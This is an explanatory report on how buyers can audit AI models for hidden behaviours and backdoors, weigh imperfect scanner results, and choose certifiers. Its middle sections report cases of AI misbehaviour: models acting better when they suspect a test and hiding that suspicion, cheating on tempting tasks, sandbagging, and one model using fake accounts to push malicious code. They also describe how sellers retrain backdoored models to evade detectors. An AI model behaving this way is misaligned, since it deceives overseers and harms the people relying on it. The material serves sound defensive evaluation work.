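An auditor who suspects a particular tendency can test for it without knowing when it appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao et al., 2026) measures how readily a model picks up a behavior when training can change only a small part of the model. A model that already has the tendency in some settings should need a smaller change to show it everywhere than a model that lacks it.

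The test has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior. They don't need to include the situation that brings it out.
2. Train a copy of the model on the examples for about 100 steps, but allow only a random fraction p of the trainable weights to change. In the larger models, the trainable weights are those of an adapter added to the model.
3. At regular intervals, have an AI judge score how strongly the model shows the behavior on new prompts.
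4. Train another copy with all the trainable weights free to change, and score it in the same way.
5. Repeat the process with a model that is thought not to have the tendency, or with unrelated behaviors.

The result is the ratio of the two scores:

R = e(p) ÷ e(1)

Here e(p) is the score after training only a fraction p of the trainable weights, and e(1) is the score after training all of them. If the judge gives 40 points after limited training and 50 after full training, R is 0.8. A ratio much higher than the control's suggests that the tendency was already there. The fraction matters because neither model learns anything when too few weights can change, and both learn the behavior easily when too many can. Most of the useful results came from fractions between 3% and 25%.

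Kane and colleagues first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when told in their instructions that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting techniques, with 100 answers each, failed to distinguish these models from controls. Training 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their controls.

They then tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. These models had learned their tendencies from conversations and had received the stronger training against admitting them. Most tools had failed on models with this combination in the original study. The method distinguished all seven from ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights could change. Its 200 training examples for each model showed behavior related to the model's tendency, not the tendency itself. For the model skeptical of AI regulation, for example, the examples contained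 dismissals of internal safety checks and calls for rapid deployment.

Two features of the test make the seven-out-of-seven result less impressive. Kane and colleagues chose models whose tendencies were clear in comparison with Qwen3-14B, and subtler tendencies might be harder to separate. The control also had none of the AuditBench training, so fine-tuning in general could account for part of the difference. Soopal and colleagues found this problem with sandbagging probes. The problem is less of a concern for the five small models, because their controls had been fine-tuned too.

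The method also worked on tendencies that nobody is known to have planted. Other researchers had searched a huge number of prompts for odd behavior in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained it on each of the three behaviors, changing 5% of the adapter's weights. R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two. Before this training, the model had shown no sign of the false claims on their own test prompts.

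One reason for caution is that insulting people and promoting drugs might be harder to teach because developers usually train models not to do either, whether or not the model has a hidden tendency to make false claims about code. Comparing the model with another would help. Kane and colleagues made such a comparison for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which expresses apparent emotional distress in long conversations. Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights to show nearly as much distress as with full training, while two models without this tendency fell well short at the same fractions.

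A buyer with the weights can afford to run the method, since each run on the small models took 14 to 89 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. However, the buyer has to guess the tendency first and write examples of it. A company worried about its purchasing assistant could write 200 recommendations that blatantly favor one supplier, but nobody knows how well this would work if the model favored a different one. The method also doesn't show when a tendency appears, and Kane and colleagues didn't establish how often it misses a tendency or flags a sound model.

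An investigating agent could be combined with limited-parameter fine-tuning. The agent's ten guesses would be the behaviors to test, and the fine-tuning would help tell the right guess from the wrong ones. Kane and colleagues haven't tested this combination.

### Tendencies in released models

A buyer can also look for a tendency by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and comparing the results. The security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied who the code was for. It ran each task five times under each of 121 variations and had an AI judge look for security flaws in the code.

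Without any added details, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentions of the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. In another test, the model repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur group with severe security flaws, including an administrator's page anyone could open. Its websites for a football fan club had much less serious flaws.

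The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each variation produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. Among 120 comparisons, chance could produce a few gaps of about this size. But chance is a less likely explanation because the effect was especially strong for subjects politically sensitive in China, and it was often even stronger in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The AI judge was right about 91% of the time when CrowdStrike checked it against a person. Its mistakes would explain the gap only if they depended on the political details.

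CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected the code it wrote. A deliberate backdoor could produce a similar pattern, but an 8-point rise in ordinary security flaws would be a rather unreliable way to compromise a target.

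The refusals are easier to explain, since they fit the legal explanation well. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning a full answer in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the weights. A buyer who downloads the model to write software may not expect them.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as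 likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

The political answers probably reflect what Chinese law requires, whereas the weak resistance to malicious requests could simply mean that DeepSeek did less safety training, so neither needs a secret plan to explain it. CAISI also has a political role. It did the work under a presidential plan for American leadership in AI, and in its announcement the Secretary of Commerce said that American AI "dominates". The measurements are still useful to a buyer, but they may not apply to other Chinese models or to newer ones from DeepSeek. CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 measured ability in areas such as mathematics and software engineering, so it doesn't show whether these tendencies have changed. Neither CrowdStrike's article nor CAISI's announcement includes a response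 from DeepSeek.

CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where the company will use it. For the purchasing assistant, the company could swap the suppliers' names in pairs of similar offers. If the model's choice follows the name instead of the offer, the company has found the bias. Such tests need many trials, since a small bias is easy to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, a buyer would need roughly 400 results with the detail being tested and 400 without it.

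### Models that suspect a test

Most of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model that can recognize tests might behave well in them and differently afterwards.

The most capable models now often consider whether they are being evaluated. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report on how easily monitors can catch AI systems doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.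 Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

Suspicion of a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior. Anthropic examined its models' internal activations during audits and found signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

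A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the model cheated in 7% of runs. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the author's other tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed grading. The author calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days.

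A buyer can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Written reasoning may also reveal less as models improve. The December report found that, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work may be able to carry out a bad plan without writing it down.

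Models' awareness of testing also makes it hard to tell whether a new model is better than the last one. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the better behavior.

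Bad behavior in a test is informative even if the model says it thought nothing was real. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault. Good behavior is weaker evidence, because both a sound model and one that has recognized the test may behave well.

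A buyer can reduce this problem by replaying real requests from its own records instead of inventing them. It can also run some of them with and without a line saying they are part of a test, as peralice did, and treat any large difference as a warning. After deployment, it can keep a tally of the model's decisions, which could expose a bias even if the model passed every audit.

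## Turning imperfect tests into a purchase decision

All of these tests miss some tainted models, and most also flag some sound ones. How a buyer should respond to a result depends on the test's error rates, how common the defect is, and how much it would cost.

### What a scan result is worth

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 models, the results would be:

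| | Backdoored | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is 90 ÷ 5,085, or about 1.8%. For a model that passes, the probability is 10 ÷ 94,915, or about 1 in 9,500. If a backdoor would cost the buyer $10 million, the expected loss is $10,000 before the scan, about $1,050 after a pass, and about $177,000 after a flag.

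This is an application of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds (here 1 to 999):

odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate ÷ false positive rate

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate)

With this scanner, a flag multiplies the odds by 18 and a pass divides them by 9.5, however common backdoors are.

The scan is worth paying for only if the result could change what the buyer does. Suppose the model is worth $50,000 more to the buyer than the next best option, ignoring the risk of a backdoor. Rejecting flagged models saves $9,000 in expected losses. But the buyer gives up the model 5.1% of the time, which costs about $2,540 on average, so the scan is worth about $6,460. If the model were worth over $177,000 more than the next best option, the buyer would do better to use it even after a flag, and the scan would be worth nothing on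 its own.

A flag is therefore often a reason to test further. If a second, different scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's, a model that both flagged would have about a 24% chance of containing a backdoor. Real scanners may share blind spots and false alarms, so a second result usually adds less information than this.

Most flags are false alarms in practice too. JFrog (2025) found that more than 96% of the models Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked as unsafe were false positives. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, but this result is expected when malware is rare. It also reported that more than 28,000 models, including one with 3 million monthly downloads, carried a "suspicious" label, which encourages users to ignore the label.

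This problem can go unnoticed in experiments because they usually include many tainted cases. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors looked for sabotage in research records and were told to start by assuming a 50% chance of sabotage. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones, so most of their flags were right. If 1% of cases were sabotaged and the auditors' error rates stayed the same, only 1.6% of their flags would be right.

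### When the seller has tried the same scanner

A seller who plants a backdoor can also run a public scanner and keep changing the model until it passes. Suppose this lowers the detection rate to 30%. Then 70 of the 100 backdoored models pass, and about 1 in 1,360 passing models has a backdoor. The expected loss after a pass is about $7,370, not much below the original $10,000. For the buyer with $50,000 to gain, the value of the scan falls from $6,460 to about $490.

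Researchers have seen detection rates fall this way. Soopal and colleagues' sandbagging detector went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing after they retrained a model to evade it. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that the ranking of methods for finding poisoned training examples reverses once the attacker knows which method the defender is using.

A seller may also escape a test by choosing a different way to cheat. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a sandbagging test that looks for unusual patterns in a model's benchmark answers. When set to flag 10% of genuine models, the test caught 10 of 11 cases where a model underperformed on selected questions, but only 2 of 11 where it underperformed evenly across questions. A vendor who reports only the first result would give buyers far too much confidence in the test.

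Sellers of hosted models can swap the model even after the sale. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider who recognizes test questions can send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Keeping the questions secret helps only until the provider learns to recognize them. If the buyer downloads the weights, the seller can't swap the model after delivery, and the buyer can scan the same file again when better methods appear.

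Adaptation also changes which backdoored models get through. Suppose half come from careless sellers, whose models the scanner catches 90% of the time, and half from sellers who adapt, whose models it catches 30% of the time. The scanner catches 60% of backdoored models overall, but seven in eight of those it misses come from sellers who adapt.

### The inputs nobody knows

Nobody knows what share of models have a backdoor in their weights. Researchers have counted models that contain malware, but even these counts depend on the scanner. Ali and Case (2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*) ran 145,000 recently uploaded models and watched what they did to the computer. They found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600. Four existing scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41, so the weakest would have given a rate of about 1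 in 8,800. An earlier study that they cite found 91 malicious models among 705,000, or about 1 in 7,700.

The detection rate for real attackers' backdoors is also unknown, and the 13 sound models in Microsoft's test are too few to estimate a false positive rate precisely. A higher false positive rate mainly makes flags less informative. If it were 20% in the original example, a flagged model would have only a 0.45% chance of containing a backdoor, but the expected loss after a pass would rise only to about $1,250.

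A buyer can still try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. The table keeps the 5% false positive rate and the $10 million loss, although few buyers know the loss precisely either.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a flag | Chance after a pass | Expected loss after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 15% | 1 in 940 | $10,600 |
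| 1 in 100 | 30% | 5.7% | 1 in 135 | $73,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 | $1,050 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.6% | 1 in 1,360 | $7,370 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.02% | 1 in 950,000 | $11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.006% | 1 in 136,000 | $74 |

In every row except the second, a buyer with $50,000 to gain should use a model that passes. So this buyer needs only good reason to think that backdoors are rarer than 1 in 100 or that the scanner is better than 30%, not exact figures.

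### A game between a seller and a buyer who can check

These calculations treat the share of tainted models as fixed, but sellers may cheat more when buyers check less. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, analyze this as a game between one seller and one buyer:

1. The seller lists several models, each with a price and a claimed quality.
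2. The buyer orders one or walks away.
3. The seller decides which model to deliver. At the same time, the buyer decides whether to pay for a test and what score to require. A buyer who tests pays for the model only if it reaches that score.

The seller never gains by delivering something in between, so the choice is between the model ordered and the worst one on the list. What happens next depends on the test:

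- If it costs more than the buyer could lose by accepting the worst model, the buyer doesn't test and the seller always cheats.
- If it is affordable but too inaccurate, the seller still always cheats, and the buyer's best response is to reject whatever arrives. A buyer who foresees this won't order a better model in the first place.
- If it is both affordable and accurate enough, the seller cheats some of the time and the buyer tests some of the time.

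In the last case, the probability of cheating is

q = [(1 − a)(U − p) + c] ÷ [(1 − b)(p − u) + (1 − a)(U − p)]

Here p is the price, c is the cost of the test, U and u are what the ordered model and the worst model are worth to the buyer, and a and b are their respective chances of passing. At this value of q, the buyer does equally well with or without testing. Cheating becomes more common as the test gets more expensive and less common as it gets more accurate.

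In the earlier lemons example, the ordered model is worth $100,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $80,000, while the worst model is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If the price is $90,000, the test costs $2,000, and the test has the original scanner's error rates (a is 95% and b is 10%), the seller cheats about 4% of the time and the buyer tests about 98% of the time. On average, the buyer gains about $6,850 and the seller about $9,510, whereas each would gain $10,000 if quality were visible. Both would benefit from a cheaper or more accurate test.

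If the detection rate is 30% instead, the seller always cheats. Even when the buyer always tests, cheating earns the seller $80,000 × 70%, or $56,000, on average, while honesty earns $10,000 × 95%, or $9,500. With these prices and costs, honesty is worthwhile for the seller only if the test's detection rate is above about 88%.

A cheap, accurate test can also fail if the buyer has no reason to use it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a poor model is worth 11 and costs 9, while an excellent one is worth 1,000 and costs 10. A buyer who orders the excellent model and receives the poor one still gains 1, so checking isn't worth even a tiny fee. The seller knows this and always delivers the poor model. The buyer is therefore better off ordering the poor model for 9 and gaining 2, even though an excellent model would bring a gain of 990. Raising the price of the excellent model can help both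 sides, because the buyer would then lose enough by receiving a poor one to make checking worthwhile.

### Does the game apply to hidden behavior?

The game defines quality as the share of results that meet the buyer's criteria, such as correct predictions. In their numerical example, Li and colleagues use five image classifiers with accuracies from about 86% to 95%. A few hundred test images are enough to distinguish the best from the worst, and if testing is free, the buyer does almost as well as they would with full information.

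An accuracy test can't detect a backdoor, so a and b are equal in the game. Cheating then always pays more, because a tainted model is as likely to pass as a clean one and costs less to supply. Adding test images or making the test free doesn't change this.

The biased purchasing assistant fits the game better, provided the buyer thinks to run the name-swapping test. For backdoors, the buyer could replace the accuracy test with a scanner, but the results would then depend on an unknown detection rate that the seller may be able to lower.

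In the game, the seller earns only the price minus the cost, but a saboteur would also gain from using the backdoor. If using the backdoor were worth another $1 million in the example above, the detection rate would have to exceed 99% to make honesty more profitable. The game also leaves out lasting damage to a seller's reputation, which would make cheating less attractive to an established company.

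### Is there adverse selection in model markets today?

The seller in this game cheats by choosing what to deliver, whereas in a lemons market sellers of good models leave because buyers won't pay enough for them. Evidence of cheating is therefore not necessarily evidence of adverse selection. Better evidence of adverse selection would be that developers keep their soundest models off the market, or that more sound models go on sale, at higher prices, once buyers have a reliable test. Researchers could also check whether sellers who display a certificate are better or worse than the rest, as Benjamin Edelman did for websites in a study covered in the next section.

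Low use of good models isn't enough to show adverse selection, because people may underuse a model even when they know it is good. In one version of Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants could see exactly which AI systems were good, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than if they had delegated every decision.

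No study appears to have measured adverse selection in the market for model weights. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that it could develop if people start selling fine-tuned models instead of sharing them for free. In the paper's simulated market, 40% of sellers misrepresent their model's writing style. Having the platform check the style cut the average error in sellers' claims by about two thirds, and combining those checks with payment tied to accurate claims cut it by 96%. But about 96% of sellers took part even without checks, so the simulation doesn't show good sellers leaving. It covers only one round of trading, which gives them little opportunity to leave.

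The closest real-world evidence comes from services that resell access to hosted models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, which 187 research papers had used, and tested three popular ones in late 2025. The study compared the answers from 24 endpoints (the addresses that customers send requests to) with the known patterns of different models. Eleven of the 24 (46%) didn't match the advertised model. Two services answered requests for OpenAI's GPT-5 with text that appeared to come from GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price.

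Most of these mismatches are probably real. In a controlled test, the method wrongly flagged 3% of matching endpoints and missed 5% of mismatched ones. If those rates apply here, about 96% of the flags are correct, because mismatches were so common. In a market where only 1 endpoint in 1,000 was mismatched, about 3% of the method's flags would be correct. A mismatch doesn't prove intent to deceive, though, and some were between closely related models.

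A match doesn't guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a medical exam when accessed through Google but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though its answers matched the right model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers saved money by reducing how much the model could reason before answering.

This market resembles a lemons market in two ways. Price didn't predict how much worse an endpoint performed than the official one, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest link. And people who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, so they had little reputation to lose. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether honest resellers had left, and their results cover only three services.

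Openly listed providers seem to do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tested 26 endpoints on OpenRouter, a site that shows customers which company handles their requests. Its method flagged each endpoint in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. In the same tests, it always detected a provider that replaced a quarter of its answers with those of a model from another family. But it missed one closer substitute, an earlier version of the advertised model, 93% of the time even when that version supplied a quarter of the answers. The study also assumed that the 26 endpoints were honest and excluded ten others with unusual settings.

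Named companies don't always deliver the original model either. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta released. Some providers may have quantized the model to save money, which can be reasonable if they tell their customers.

### Why the problem may stay small

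One reason is that copying a model costs almost nothing. Sellers in the lemons example leave when the price falls below $80,000, but a developer who has already trained a model has little reason to withdraw it when the price is low. Many developers give their models away. Low prices or low adoption could still discourage them from training the next model, and a small developer whose model nobody trusts may give up.

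Reputation also protects buyers, especially when they deal with large companies. In the example above, delivering the worst model earns the seller an extra $70,000. If the seller has a 1% chance of being caught and losing all its future business, cheating loses money on average when its expected future profits exceed $7 million. A smaller seller can still profit from cheating, and an anonymous one may open a new account if caught.

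This protection depends on customers noticing the defect. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantized models in public registries that don't work at all. A user will usually discover this quickly and can avoid that supplier next time. Repeated dealing helps much less with a backdoor, which customers may never notice. Still, a single public discovery could ruin an established developer, so even a small chance of being caught may deter it.

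Adverse selection is also weaker where sellers don't know about the defects in their own models, though their buyers are no safer.

The evidence suggests that cheating is a serious problem among anonymous resellers and less common among providers with a reputation to protect. It doesn't establish adverse selection in either group. A buyer's choice of seller can matter as much as the choice of scanner. Switching from sellers with 1 tainted model in 100 to sellers with 1 in 1,000 cuts the risk tenfold, slightly more than a pass from the 90% scanner does.

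## Choosing a certifier: evidence from other markets

A buyer who can't run a scanner or train a copy of a suspect model may prefer to rely on a certifier, a third party that examines a product and vouches for a stated property. Certificates for AI models are new, but researchers have measured how certifiers behave in older markets, including website privacy, factory pollution, bonds and surgery. The results range from a seal that was more common on bad websites than on good ones to an audit reform that cut false reports by 80%. Much depended on who paid the certifier and whether anyone checked its work.

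### Why sellers don't simply prove their quality

Buyers would have little need for certifiers if sellers of sound models proved the models' quality themselves. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers would do so under ideal conditions. Suppose five sellers have models worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000, and each can prove its model's value for free. If none does, buyers pay the average, $60,000, so the best seller gains $40,000 by disclosing. The other four models are then worth $50,000 on average, which gives the seller of the $80,000 model a reason to disclose too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst seller stays silent and buyers can infer that its model is worth $20,000.

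If proof costs money, the process stops partway. When each proof costs $15,000, the top three sellers still disclose. The fourth would gain only $10,000 by setting itself apart from the worst, so neither discloses and each sells for $30,000.

Unraveling also requires sellers to know their own quality, and buyers to notice what sellers disclose, understand it and treat silence as a bad sign. Dranove and Jin describe several markets where unraveling failed. Before a US law required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing didn't disclose the fat content, and the fattiest dressings lost significant sales once the labels appeared. Among one common type of American health insurer, only about half voluntarily published quality scores through the industry's main rating body. Some of the others submitted their data but told the rating body not to publish the results.

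Buyers may also ignore what sellers disclose. When the US government published ratings of its retirees' health plans, only 0.7% of the retirees switched plans because of the ratings. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, but only $1.11 averaged over all the retirees.

Unraveling is even less likely for hidden behavior in AI models. A seller may not know that its model has a backdoor, and a seller whose model has none can't prove it. Forcing developers to publish every test for hidden behavior could also lead them to run fewer tests. Economic theory predicts that a drug company might similarly run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all its findings.

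### Why a certifier may reveal little

A certifier could fill the gap, but it may earn more by telling buyers very little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in 1999 for a certifier with no competitors. Suppose the values of models are evenly spread between nothing and $100,000, and the certifier can see each model's exact value at no cost. It charges just under $50,000 and certifies every seller who pays, whatever it finds. If all pay, a certified model is worth $50,000 on average and sells for that. Buyers assume that a model without a certificate is worthless, so even the seller of an excellent model pays. The certifier collects nearly the whole sale price, and buyers learn nothing about which models are worth more.

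If the certifier published exact values instead, sellers of poor models wouldn't pay for a certificate. Its most profitable single price would be $25,000, which only the better half of sellers would pay. Averaged over all sellers, that would bring in $12,500 each, a quarter as much.

The example is extreme because real buyers don't assume that every uncertified product is worthless. A certifier that can charge more for a better grade may also choose to reveal everything it knows, according to later work that Dranove and Jin cite. Still, the theory helps explain why certifiers often give only a pass or fail even when they know much more.

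### The TRUSTe seal

In the early years of online shopping, many websites paid to display a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked whether certified sites were safer than others. He compared TRUSTe's membership list for January 2006 with ratings of about half a million popular sites from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

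| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without one | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if

P(certificate | sound) > P(certificate | unsound)

A certificate is evidence that a seller is sound only if sound sellers are more likely to have it than unsound ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this condition. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites, so the odds that a site was untrustworthy were about 2.2 times as high if it had the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

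A bad site could easily get TRUSTe's seal because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. TRUSTe also earned a fee only when it granted a certificate. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Good sites may also have had less reason to apply. Dranove and Jin point out that a firm with a strong reputation may not need a certificate.

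Certified sites seem to have been more trustworthy at first. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. (The 5.4% in the table covers only certified sites that were among the most popular.) Edelman suggests that the first members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could exploit until users noticed. He had no record of how sites behaved in 1998, so he assumed that they behaved as they did later.

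BBBOnLine, a competing program, checked applicants more carefully and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business group that handles customer complaints. Its members look better in the table, but three bad sites are too few to rule out chance. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, its members looked worse, though this could also be chance. Careful checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the program to new applicants.

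TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and every site it certified had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. Of the four bad members Edelman had named, TRUSTe said two had left, one had appeared on its list by mistake, and the last would have to submit its software to a new certification program. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two that left had held the seal for at least 8 and 13 months while behaving badly.

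The objection about SiteAdvisor is partly fair. TRUSTe vouched that a site followed its stated privacy policy, which a site could do while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. But a user who saw the seal probably took it to mean that the site was safe. The 12% rejection rate is a weaker defense, because a certifier that rejected good and bad applicants at the same 12% rate would not help buyers tell them apart.

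TRUSTe also failed to recheck some of its members. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case. Its chief executive called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The law firm Winston & Strawn reports that the company said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total.

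### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make certifiers honest comes from audits of factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant chose and paid. The rules looked strict because they made auditors renew their license every two years, limited a firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and let the state bar anyone who filed false reports.

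Low prices were one sign that the system wasn't working. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

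The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
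3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked some plants that were still under the old system. For one air pollutant, soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

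| Audit system | Auditors' readings at 75–100% of the limit | Engineers' readings in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, though the table shows that some auditors were still misreporting results. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new terms, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

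The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% drop. Plants had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off power or water to about 10% of them in the year before the study.

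The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce one another, because random assignment without rechecks would leave room for bribes, and rechecks alone would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped, but the researchers didn't randomize that change separately. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

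### When certifiers compete for customers

Competition among certifiers may not help buyers, because the certifier's customer is often the seller. Companies that issue bonds, for example, choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Becker and Milbourn, which found that ratings became more favorable to issuers and less informative as the rating agency Fitch gained market share against its two larger rivals. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake.

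Ratings can be biased even if every agency is honest. Each makes some mistakes, and an issuer that asks several agencies and publishes only the best rating will usually publish one that is too high.

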